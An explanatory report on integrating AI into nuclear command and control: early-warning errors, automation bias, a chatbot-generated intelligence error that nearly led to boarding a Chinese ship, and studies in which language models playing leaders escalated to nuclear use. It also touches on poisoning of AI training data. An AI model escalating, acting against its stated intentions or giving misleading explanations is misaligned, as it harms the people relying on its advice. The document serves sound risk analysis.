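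In 1980, duty officers could notice such a problem by comparing two displays. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts for one display, and NORAD separately sent its own analysis for the other. The chip corrupted only one of them. If fusion software replaced both displays with a single picture, officers could read it more easily but would have nothing to compare it with.

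Podvig imagines the 1980 incident with an assessment from sophisticated AI on the screen instead of a column of numbers. At the time, Strategic Air Command could phone NORAD and ask what the sensors showed. With AI, a call might not settle the matter if the people at NORAD did not know how the software had produced its assessment either. Podvig also doubts that a human in the loop is much of a guarantee, since the officers in 1980 gave the faulty display a lot of weight even though they could see the sensor data.

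Several of the changes made after these incidents made the checks more independent. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers. After the second alarm in June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

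Two separate AI models are better than one, but they may still make the same mistakes if developers trained them on the same data. Engineers would have to test how often this happens, because they cannot infer it from each model's error rate.

Independence has practical drawbacks, though. When GAO examined the subject again in 1985, it listed among the problems that computers at NORAD and other commands did not process data identically. Different answers can confuse officers when they have no time to spare. Identical processing would remove that confusion, but any software error would then affect every command.

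### Learning from attacks that never happened

It is much easier to train software to recognise a missile launch than a nuclear attack, because a machine-learning model needs examples of what it is meant to find. Developers have plenty of data on launches, because states test missiles often. They also have records of things that only resemble launches. By 2000, Forden and colleagues wrote, Russia had more than 15 years' experience with its satellites and an "enviable database" of natural phenomena. But no state has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so a model has no real example of one to learn from.

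Developers can train models on simulated attacks instead, but the simulations depend on assumptions about what an attack would look like. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, a model might learn to treat a warning of five missiles as a false alarm. That would have been correct during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but the model might also miss a real attack by a few missiles aimed at command centres. Simulated data are often cleaner than real data, so a model might do well in tests and then misread a noisy signal from an ageing radar.

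AI early-warning systems are also hard to test. Nobody can measure the share of real attacks that a system detects, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. The false-alarm rate is easier to study, since developers can replay years of recorded signals. But showing with 95% confidence that a system raises a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 10,000 would take about 80 years of daily records without a single false alarm. Developers can learn faster by testing thousands of individual signals, though serious false alarms have often come from events or combinations of events that nobody thought to test.

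Warning systems have repeatedly mistaken harmless objects for missiles. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. In October 1979, another radar mistook part of a falling rocket for a launch. GAO concluded that such false warnings could happen again because no system can cover every exception.

When a signal is unfamiliar, rule-based software follows its rules even if they no longer make sense, while a machine-learning model may assign the signal to whichever category it most resembles. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) warns that deep-learning models, which pass data through many layers of artificial neurons, can give wrong answers with high confidence. An image model, for example, may detect an object that isn't there. In a warning system, such a model could report a missile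 that does not exist or miss a real one, even if no adversary had tampered with its data. Saltini's evidence concerns deep learning in general, so it does not show how often a specialised missile classifier would make these mistakes.

A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts scored at 90% turn out to be real. Developers can check this for launches but not for attacks. The mix of training data can also distort the score. Suppose half of the training examples are attacks and the model learns to give a certain kind of signal a score of 99%. If only one in a million real-world signals comes from an attack, the true chance that this kind of signal is an attack is about 1 in 10,000. Developers can correct for this only with a realistic estimate of that rate, and an officer who sees "99%" on a screen can't tell whether they used one.

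### The case for using AI

Leaving the existing systems alone is not obviously the safe choice, because they are not fully reliable. GAO found in 1985 that false events had continued after NORAD's repairs. Sensors now collect far more data, and Agahi warns that analysts may struggle to process it quickly enough in a crisis.

Fewer false tracks would help. If Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force cut the illustrative false-alarm rate to a tenth, and missed no more attacks than before, the chance that a single alarm was real in a calm period would rise from 1% to 9%. Officers would probably take the remaining alarms more seriously, and an adversary would see fewer unexplained alerts. After the 1980 incidents, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might notice American bombers preparing for take-off and raise their own alert in response, and an official could not rule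 it out.

AI could also detect faulty equipment by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings. Agahi points out that technical failures caused several past false alarms. Such software might have caught the 1980 error quickly, because the command posts were receiving contradictory numbers. At one point a display showed that 220 missiles had already hit their targets, although nobody had reported an explosion.

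But simple rules could have caught this too, and NORAD fixed the problem without AI. It added programs that checked each outgoing message against the original data, and it stopped using the attack format for line checks. To prevent a repeat of 1979, the military spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. AI is more likely to be worth its risks for subtle faults that engineers would find it hard to write a rule for, such as a sensor whose readings slowly drift.

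The third benefit is time. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine sensor data faster, confirm threats sooner and produce fewer false positives. This is plausible, but they infer it from official plans rather than test results. Saltini adds that AI could spot launch preparations in satellite images, which might warn leaders before any missile took off. Horowitz and colleagues also argue that well-designed automation can give people more time and reduce accidents, and point to its record in airliners and nuclear power plants. Those industries can draw on a great deal of operating experience to correct mistakes, but nuclear warning systems have very little experience of a real nuclear attack.

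Faster software does not always end a false alarm sooner. In June 1980, officers had the information they needed within minutes, but their procedures kept the alert going. Rushed deployment is another danger. Soviet radars gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and engineers added satellites to extend this towards 30. Petrov believed that the authorities had rushed the equipment into service and then tried to blame him for its flaws. Su and colleagues cite the case as a warning about immature or poorly tested systems, and think greater reliance on AI could increase both false positives and false negatives.

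### When each side is right

The advocates have the better argument for narrow tasks with plenty of real data, such as filtering false tracks from one type of sensor. Developers can test the software on recorded signals, then run it beside the existing system for several years without letting it trigger anything. If it produces fewer false alarms and still detects every known test launch, it is an improvement. Saltini likewise thinks AI is most useful in narrow functions that have backup systems and human oversight.

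The critics are right to worry about a model that has to decide whether a launch is an attack, since it would depend on simulations and might lack the political context. They are also right to worry if a single model interprets the data from all the sensors, or if officers can no longer see the original readings. A government could also lose the benefits of a better classifier by using it to justify dropping the second confirmation. With the illustrative figures for a calm period, an alarm from one sensor with a tenth of the usual false alarms is still much weaker evidence of an attack than alarms from two ordinary sensors that fail independently.

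Designers also have to decide what happens when the AI and the older software disagree. If the AI can cancel an alarm, it will reduce false alarms but might suppress a real warning. If it can raise an alarm by itself, it might catch an attack that the older software would miss, but it will also cause more false alarms. It would be safer to show officers both results, along with the sensor data, and let neither program overrule the other. But officers would need time to compare them, and a missile from a nearby submarine might leave them very little.

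## How can AI advice sway a decision that a human still makes?

The United States promises that its president will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and few advocates of AI in NC3 object. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of NC3 altogether, because it will greatly improve early warning and detection. He thinks only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president.

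Presidents can't watch a missile launch for themselves, so they learn about an attack from displays, reports and briefings, any of which AI may have shaped. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a presentation for the Pugwash arms control conferences, Lin (2025) asks what a "human in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens that GPT controlled.

### A leader's half hour

This table uses the earlier example of a missile that lifts off from Russia and arrives 30 minutes later. The times are illustrative because governments do not publish exact times for each step. They assume the president wants to be able to launch the land-based missiles before the warheads hit them. The table leaves nine minutes for the decision, in line with the common estimate of less than ten.

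| Minutes after lift-off | What happens | Could AI speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A satellite detects the heat of the engines | Hardly, because the sensor has to see the missile first |
| 2–5 | Officers assess the satellite data | Yes |
| 5–10 | Staff connect the president and advisers; radars pick up the missile | Partly: software can draft the briefing, but the missile still has to rise above the radar's horizon |
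| 10–19 | The president hears the assessment and the options, and decides | A clearer briefing would help |
| 19–25 | Officers verify the order and send it, and crews launch | A little, since people still check the codes |
| 25–30 | Safety margin before the first warheads land | No |

These times make it possible to test the advocates' claim that faster analysis buys time. Suppose that software cuts the officers' assessment from three minutes to one, and the conference is ready at minute 8 instead of minute 10. The president does not automatically gain two minutes, because two things have to happen before a well-informed decision can begin:

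**Time to decide = latest minute for an order − the later of (conference ready, second sensor confirms)**

In the table, the president has 19 − 10 = 9 minutes with data from both types of sensor. The faster software doesn't change that if the radars still confirm the attack at minute 10. Hearing the options in the two minutes before confirmation would help somewhat, but a president who decided then would be relying on a single type of sensor. It would be more useful if software helped officers verify and send the order one minute faster. The president could then wait until minute 20 to decide, and would have ten minutes with both sensors' data.

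A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes. In the table, everything except the decision takes 21 minutes, so the president could not launch in time unless officers skipped steps or did several at once. If AI and simpler procedures cut those 21 minutes to 13, the president would then be able to launch on warning, but would have only two minutes to decide.

Governments may also use up the minutes they save. A military command could add another round of consultation, or demand a faster assessment simply because the software can deliver one. Rivals can react, for example by moving submarines closer or speeding up their own attack planning. At the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore, military officials from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China warned that AI was speeding up battlefield decisions so much that people could not evaluate the situation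 in time, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. They meant combat in general, not nuclear launches, but the same competition could affect nuclear forces.

AI gives leaders more time to decide only if it speeds up a step that is delaying the decision and the government reserves the saved minutes for deliberation. It also helps if rivals do not respond by attacking faster. These conditions are easier to meet in a crisis that lasts for days. If staff can prepare an option in minutes instead of hours, leaders have more time to discuss it. Shanahan thinks that in a missile attack, the risks of much faster decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

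### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite having better evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task that involved watching gauges and responding to events. They gave some of the students a computer aid and told them that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it about 40% of the time, while students without one missed the same events about 3% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

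Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to national security in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. This tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The researchers could not assign knowledge of AI at random, so the result does not prove that a short training course would make officers too trusting, but it suggests that commanders should test the effect of such a course before relying on it.

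Neither experiment involved nuclear warning officers, who train for false alarms and work with colleagues who can challenge them. Petrov, for one, did not defer to his system in 1983. But the students and survey participants were under far less pressure than officers would be in a nuclear crisis. Shanahan expects automation bias to be especially dangerous when time is short, the information is ambiguous and stress is extreme.

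Better software would reduce the number of errors but could make each one harder to catch. Officers get regular practice in spotting a program's mistakes if it makes one every week, but if it fails once in ten years, most of them will never see it fail. Those who do may have to recognise the failure during a crisis. Exercises with deliberate errors could help if officers don't know when to expect them.

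### The cargo ship and the chatbot

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had wrongly said that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, an error that came from a chatbot. CNN reported the incident in September, citing anonymous sources.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives the most detailed retelling. An analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

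Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined it more closely. They found that a chatbot had produced the content and misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes a source saying the report had "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting, but it would have caused a serious confrontation with another nuclear-armed state.

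Human checks worked in this case, which is a fair point in favor of keeping people in control. But the officials had time to go back to the evidence while the ship was sailing, and they would have had much less if the report had been about missiles in flight. The standard format also hid the AI's role, because the report looked like one an analyst had written in the usual way. In 2025, Shanahan had proposed that US leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A similar label on this report might have prompted someone to check it before the aircraft took off. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them.

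The use of AI to select targets in Iran is harder to interpret. Defense One (2026) reports that military planners were using Anthropic's models in the Middle East, and that an official at the company was worried because it had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Anthropic could not see how the military was using its tools, and learned only afterwards that planners had used them to prepare a raid into Venezuela in January. The company therefore could not check whether officers were relying on the model for work that nobody had tested it on.

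On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi mentions it when warning against using AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The military used AI for targeting in the war, but the strike cannot count as a case of automation bias without evidence that AI selected the school or that an officer approved the strike because of AI advice.

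### What reaches the leader

An officer can guard against automation bias by comparing the software's answer with other evidence. Such checks might not catch another danger that Shanahan described in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech he gave in Washington in September. He said that advanced AI models increase the risk of automation bias and also bring a more insidious one, "epistemic capture". His main message was that the gravest dangers may come from AI that changes the information around commanders and shapes what they believe to be true, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

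Checking an AI assessment against other evidence is less useful if AI has also selected, translated and summarised that evidence. An officer who doubts an assessment might look up three intelligence reports that support it, without knowing that the same model drafted all of them. Even a careful check would then give the officer no independent evidence. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a related problem, "epistemic delegation", in which a private company's system may help shape the understanding of events that makes a military decision look reasonable, even though the company neither authorises the decision nor fires the weapon.

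AI can influence a choice without stating anything false. In the earlier example, missile trucks leave a Russian base after Moscow has announced an exercise. Suppose there are 20 of them. One summary might read, "Russia has dispersed 20 launchers, which would protect them during an attack on the United States." Another might read, "Russia has dispersed 20 launchers, as it did in last year's exercise." Both could be accurate, but a president would probably react to them very differently.

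Tversky and Kahneman (1981) demonstrated such a framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of participants preferred the certain result when the description gave the number of lives saved, but only 22% of a second group did when an equally accurate description gave the number of deaths.

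A menu of options can also sway the decision. Suppose a planning tool shows the president three retaliatory strikes. The president can reject all three, but someone in the conference has to think of the alternatives, such as waiting for radar confirmation or calling Moscow. The tool might omit these because its users asked only for strikes, or because the display has room only for the three options with the highest scores. In the second case, the scoring formula would have influenced the decision before the president saw any options.

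Confidence scores also affect how hard people look for alternatives. As with warnings, a score can be badly calibrated, but even a fair average can mislead. Suppose one group of analysts puts the chance that Russia is preparing an attack at 90%, and another puts it at 30%. A model that reports "60%" hides the disagreement, which may be what the president most needs to know. If the summary gave both estimates and the reason for the difference, the president could ask what new evidence would settle it.

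Human advisers also frame facts, leave out options and sound surer than they should. But a president can consult several advisers, notice when they disagree and ask them for their reasons. If every department uses the same model, it may slant all their briefings in the same direction. Asking the model why it reached a conclusion may not help much, since it can generate a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect the real cause.

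*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS, warns that such tools can lead to mistaken targets or unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control. It recommends buying only systems that meet standards for reliability and monitoring, and training commanders as well as operators. Training commanders makes sense because they may see only the final summary and need to know what to ask about it.

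### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied how language models behave when they play the leaders themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 days. Every day they chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

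All five models escalated in some form, often through arms races, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. Some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave. Rivera and colleagues also caution that the wording of their prompts probably influenced the models' behaviour.

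*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used newer models and longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each game pitted two nuclear superpowers against each other in one of seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

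Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an action and secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

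At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets, in 95% of the games. That is 20 games out of 21, and the exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. The models differed in how often they crossed each threshold:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
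|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times a simulated accident escalated the less extreme action it had chosen, so the last column is misleading about this model. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in a game about fear of a first strike.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option they did choose, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9% of all actions. Nuclear escalation seldom made opponents back down. They de-escalated after 25% of moves at the nuclear level and after 18% of moves that involved tactical nuclear use or worse.

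Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne acknowledges that the effect of time pressure can't be fully isolated. The effect is worth testing in more games because a missile's flight time also limits how long leaders have to decide.

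Payne's study had no human players, so it cites *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national-security experts and to language models. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' on many points, but the models were more aggressive overall and more sensitive to changes in the scenario. The experts were playing a game, so the comparison does not show how a real president would behave.

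AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that the King's College study examines a decision no government is likely to give to a machine. It argues that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of AI are more realistic ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Payne also says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions and that the scenarios are deliberately artificial.

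We cannot infer from these games how often a decision-support tool in NC3 would recommend nuclear use. Such a tool would advise staff instead of playing a head of state. The military could train it on other data, give it stricter instructions and limit the subjects it advises on. The game was also set up for confrontation. One side had a leader with a taste for risk, and in some scenarios a model was told that the opportunity might not come again. Real leaders have reasons for restraint that a game with winners and losers captures poorly, above all the fear of what would happen to their own people.

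In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline, so a model that gives cautious advice in a slow scenario may not do so in a fast one. Anyone testing an advisory tool should vary the time limit and the wording separately, and repeat each version many times. They should also check which options the model leaves out. The models in the games never chose concessions, even though concessions were on the list they were given. This does not show that a model would omit concessions when an officer asked for options, but that would be easy to test.

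### A second opinion for the president

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that most writing about AI and nuclear weapons is negative and covers only a small part of what analysts should discuss. One benefit could be that AI improves the debate among a leader's advisers. Close-knit groups are prone to groupthink, in which they settle on a view and stop looking for reasons to doubt it. A junior officer may hesitate to risk their career by telling a president that the plan everyone favours is a bad one, but a language model can produce the best case against it within seconds.

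During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards air strikes. After days of argument, Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet Union time to back down. A group with less time might have settled on air strikes. AI could help such a group by listing alternatives, looking for innocent explanations of the other side's moves, and showing which assumptions the preferred plan depends on.

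Some advocates also hope that AI advice would be less emotional than human advice. Rivera and colleagues mention this argument but doubt that less emotion is always an advantage. In 1962, fear made Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more careful. Payne suggests that the models in his games may have used nuclear weapons so readily partly because they lack that fear. Unemotional analysis would still help a panicking leader, as long as somebody in the room understood the human suffering each option could cause.

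Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI could make groupthink worse. If everyone uses the same model, they lose the variety of viewpoints that lets one person notice what another has missed. They also worry that commanders who rely on AI will get less practice in forming their own judgements. They make a conceptual argument and do not measure either effect, but they identify a weakness in the case for using AI as a critic, since five advisers who each ask the same model for objections may all get the same ones.

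Using several models would help somewhat. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. If advisers asked different models about a real crisis and got very different answers, they would at least know that the advice depended heavily on the choice of model. They would learn less from agreement, since models with similar training data can share mistakes, as they can in early warning.

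Advisers who read a model's assessment before writing their own may only edit it, but if they write theirs first, they can compare the two. Writing a separate assessment takes time that nobody would have after a missile launch. Military planners could get much of the benefit in peacetime by asking several models to criticise the prepared war plans from which a president would choose, and to suggest missing options.

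## Could AI give a nuclear rival a reason to strike first?

A government that avoided false alarms and checked all the AI output its leaders received could still make nuclear war more likely by frightening a rival. The rival might strike first because it expected an attack, even though neither side wanted a war.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

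### A small model of striking first

Suppose a state in a crisis has to choose between striking first and waiting. Striking first costs it F, which includes the damage that the rival's surviving weapons would do in return. If the state waits and the rival strikes, it loses S. If it waits and nothing happens, it loses nothing. When it puts the chance of an attack at *p*, the expected cost of waiting is *p* × S, so it prefers to strike if:

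**p × S > F, which means p > F ÷ S**

If S is 100 and F is 90, the state strikes only when it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If new technology lets it destroy more of the rival's weapons and F falls to 40, the threshold falls to 40%. A leader who thinks an attack is 50% likely would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though the rival's intentions are the same in both.

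The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out a lot. Leaders may refuse to start a nuclear war on moral grounds, or hope that talks will succeed, so real thresholds are probably higher. But *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) applied the same reasoning to real US and Soviet forces, comparing how badly each side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited. It found no undue instability at the time, and concluded that the types of weapons a state has and how it bases them matter more than how many it has.

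AI can affect F, S or *p*, sometimes for both sides at once:

| Use of AI | Effect in the model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a rival's missiles and submarines | Lowers the finder's F and makes the rival more afraid of attack | Less stable |
| Missile defence | Lowers the defender's F, if it works | Less stable |
| Keeping one's own NC3 working after an attack | Raises the rival's F and may lower one's own S | More stable |
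| Planning strikes faster | May raise the rival's *p* | Depends on what the rival believes |
| Reducing errors in early warning | Brings *p* closer to the truth | More stable |
| Breaking into a rival's NC3 | May lower the intruder's F; raises the victim's *p* on discovery | Less stable |

NC3 that reliably survives an attack is stabilising because the attacker has to expect retaliation. It may also make waiting less damaging for its owner, who would keep control of the remaining forces. If F is 40 and S falls from 100 to 80, the threshold rises from 40% to 50%. AI that keeps orders moving through a damaged network could help, as could new satellites. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect large constellations in low orbit to replace the few distant satellites that now handle warning and communications, so an attacker would have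 many more targets to destroy.

Schelling concluded that a state can benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to business partners who do not quite trust each other and each keep a padlock on the vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

He also asked whether each side's fear of attack keeps increasing the other's, and found that it does not when both are rational and know the facts. In his example, each side would strike if it put the chance of being attacked above 50%. If each has a 20% chance of attacking without good reason, neither strikes in self-defence, and because both know this, neither puts the chance of an attack above 20%. If one side's figure is 80%, the other attacks to protect itself, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too.

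Fear can grow step by step when warning systems are imperfect. A frightened state demands less evidence before it launches, which makes a mistaken launch more likely and gives its rival a reason to do the same. Suppose each side has a 2% chance of attacking before it reacts to the other, then adds half a percentage point for every percentage point in the other's chance of attacking. Both settle at 4%. If they add 0.9 points instead, they settle at 20%, and at 0.95 they reach 40%, where even a calm leader with an F of 40 would consider striking deliberately. Software that reacts strongly to a rival's alert level could therefore be dangerous even if it rarely makes mistakes in peacetime.

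### Finding missiles and submarines

Silos are fixed, so an attacker can locate them long before a war. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are much harder to target, but AI could make them easier to find.

Satellites now photograph the ground far more often than they used to. Fetter and Sankaran note that a pair of French satellites from the 1980s and 1990s could photograph a given place once a day. The company Planet's 21 SkySat satellites can do so six times a day on average, and the company plans to reach 30 times a day. Analysts can't study all these images by eye, but software can search them for missile trucks.

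Suppose a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need an hour to spot it in an image, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the truck could be up to 60 kilometres away. If software spotted the truck at once, that distance would shrink to 20 kilometres and the area the attacker had to cover would fall to a ninth, but that would still be more than 1,200 square kilometres for each truck. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) similarly argues that to destroy the launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them across a large country and pass on their positions, and that they would keep moving while its weapons were on the way.

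At sea, DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) describes an AI system from the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute that combines data from sonar buoys and underwater microphones with water temperature and salinity. It reportedly located submarines in about 95% of computer simulations, even when they zigzagged or released decoys. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that a fully networked system currently seemed optimistic. Finding a submarine in a simulation is also much easier than finding one in the Pacific. American submarines can stay outside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told a US congressional commission that China is building layers of sensors inside the chain but has much weaker capabilities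 beyond it.

To estimate how far such a system would lower F, suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each one. F would be 90 if even one submarine survived to retaliate, and 10 if none did.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Expected F, and the threshold in per cent if S is 100 |
|---|---|---|
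| 50% | 0.1% | 90 |
| 80% | 11% | 81 |
| 95% | 60% | 42 |
| 99% | 90% | 18 |

Better tracking barely lowers the threshold until tracking is nearly perfect, and then the threshold falls quickly. The table leaves out bombers and land-based missiles, and including them would raise F again. It also assumes that the attacker knows how well its system works. But a frightened defender might assume the worst and react to an AI system that its owner would never trust in a real attack.

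### A faster rival and a missed attack

Strategic Command hopes to prepare military options in minutes instead of hours, but that speed could seem threatening to Beijing or Moscow. Software that quickly plans retaliation could also plan a first strike, and a foreign government can't tell which use the Americans intend. Su and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which a measure that makes one state feel safer makes another feel less safe. If Chinese planners once counted on noticing several days of American preparations, faster software might convince them that they would have only hours of warning. Their *p* would then be higher at every stage of a crisis.

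This argument is about perceptions, and no government is known to have prepared to strike because a rival's NC3 became faster. Still, the argument gives the United States a reason to explain what its software is for. Improvements that help NC3 survive an attack are easier to justify than improvements in speed, since a state planning to strike first has less need for a network that works after an attack.

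Fear of missing an attack pushes in the same direction. Su and colleagues say states worry that their warning systems will miss stealthy, precise weapons, which might be conventional or nuclear. A government that expects to lose its silos without warning may adopt launch on warning. In the model, this raises the rival's *F*, because the silos might be empty when the rival's warheads arrive, but it also raises the rival's *p*, because a mistaken launch becomes more likely. The net effect on stability depends on how often the warning system gives false alarms and how much time officers have to catch them.

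Several states seem to be moving toward launch on warning. The United States cites China's new silos as evidence that China may be adopting it. In 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, said that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. Some analysts argue that India is building a similar ability, partly by putting its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which let it fit the warheads in advance. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and these efforts.

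Horowitz adds that AI might speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then choose launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. But Horowitz also notes that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

### The India–Pakistan missile exchange of May 2025

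In May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases during a short conflict. One strike hit the Nur Khan base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

The adviser was making a political statement after the fighting, so the figure is not a precise measurement, but even several minutes would have been very little time. An American president facing a missile from Russia might have nearly ten minutes to decide, with data from two types of sensor. Pakistani officers had less than a minute, if the adviser was right. The target was also near the people who would have had to give any nuclear order.

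There is no evidence that AI in either country's NC3 caused or worsened the crisis. Su and colleagues write that the missiles used AI for guidance and target recognition, but their source is a Pakistani research institute, and a missile's guidance software is not part of NC3.

Su and colleagues think the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. AI might identify the type of missile and predict its target sooner, but it could not answer the adviser's question, because radar does not show what kind of warhead a missile carries. With 45 seconds available, a confident guess from software could be worse than no answer. Pakistan would be safer if its leaders knew that enough of their weapons and communications would survive a strike to let them wait for the explosion and see whether it was nuclear. They did wait in May 2025, and the two countries soon agreed to a ceasefire.

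### Intrusions and corrupted data

"Left of launch" operations aim to stop missiles before take-off. The name refers to a timeline, where events before the launch appear to its left. These operations appeal to governments because missile defences may fail to stop missiles in flight. They also give an advantage to whoever moves first, since the attacker has to act before the launch and the defender has to launch before the attack takes effect.

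According to Su and colleagues, AI could make cyber operations against NC3 more powerful. If an intruder believed it could stop a rival's launch orders, the intruder's *F* would fall. If the rival discovered the intrusion, the rival's *p* would rise. The rival might not know whether the intruder was only collecting intelligence or preparing to cut communications before a strike. Chinese and American experts have also warned that an attack on a system with both civilian and military uses might accidentally affect nuclear forces, and that a third party might break in to provoke a war between the two countries.

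An adversary could also corrupt the data that an AI model learns from or receives. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) warns that this could reduce trust in NC3 and increase the pressure on commanders to fire their weapons before an enemy destroys them ("use them or lose them"). Disconnecting a system from the internet would not fully protect it. The paper cites Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme even though the equipment had no outside connection.

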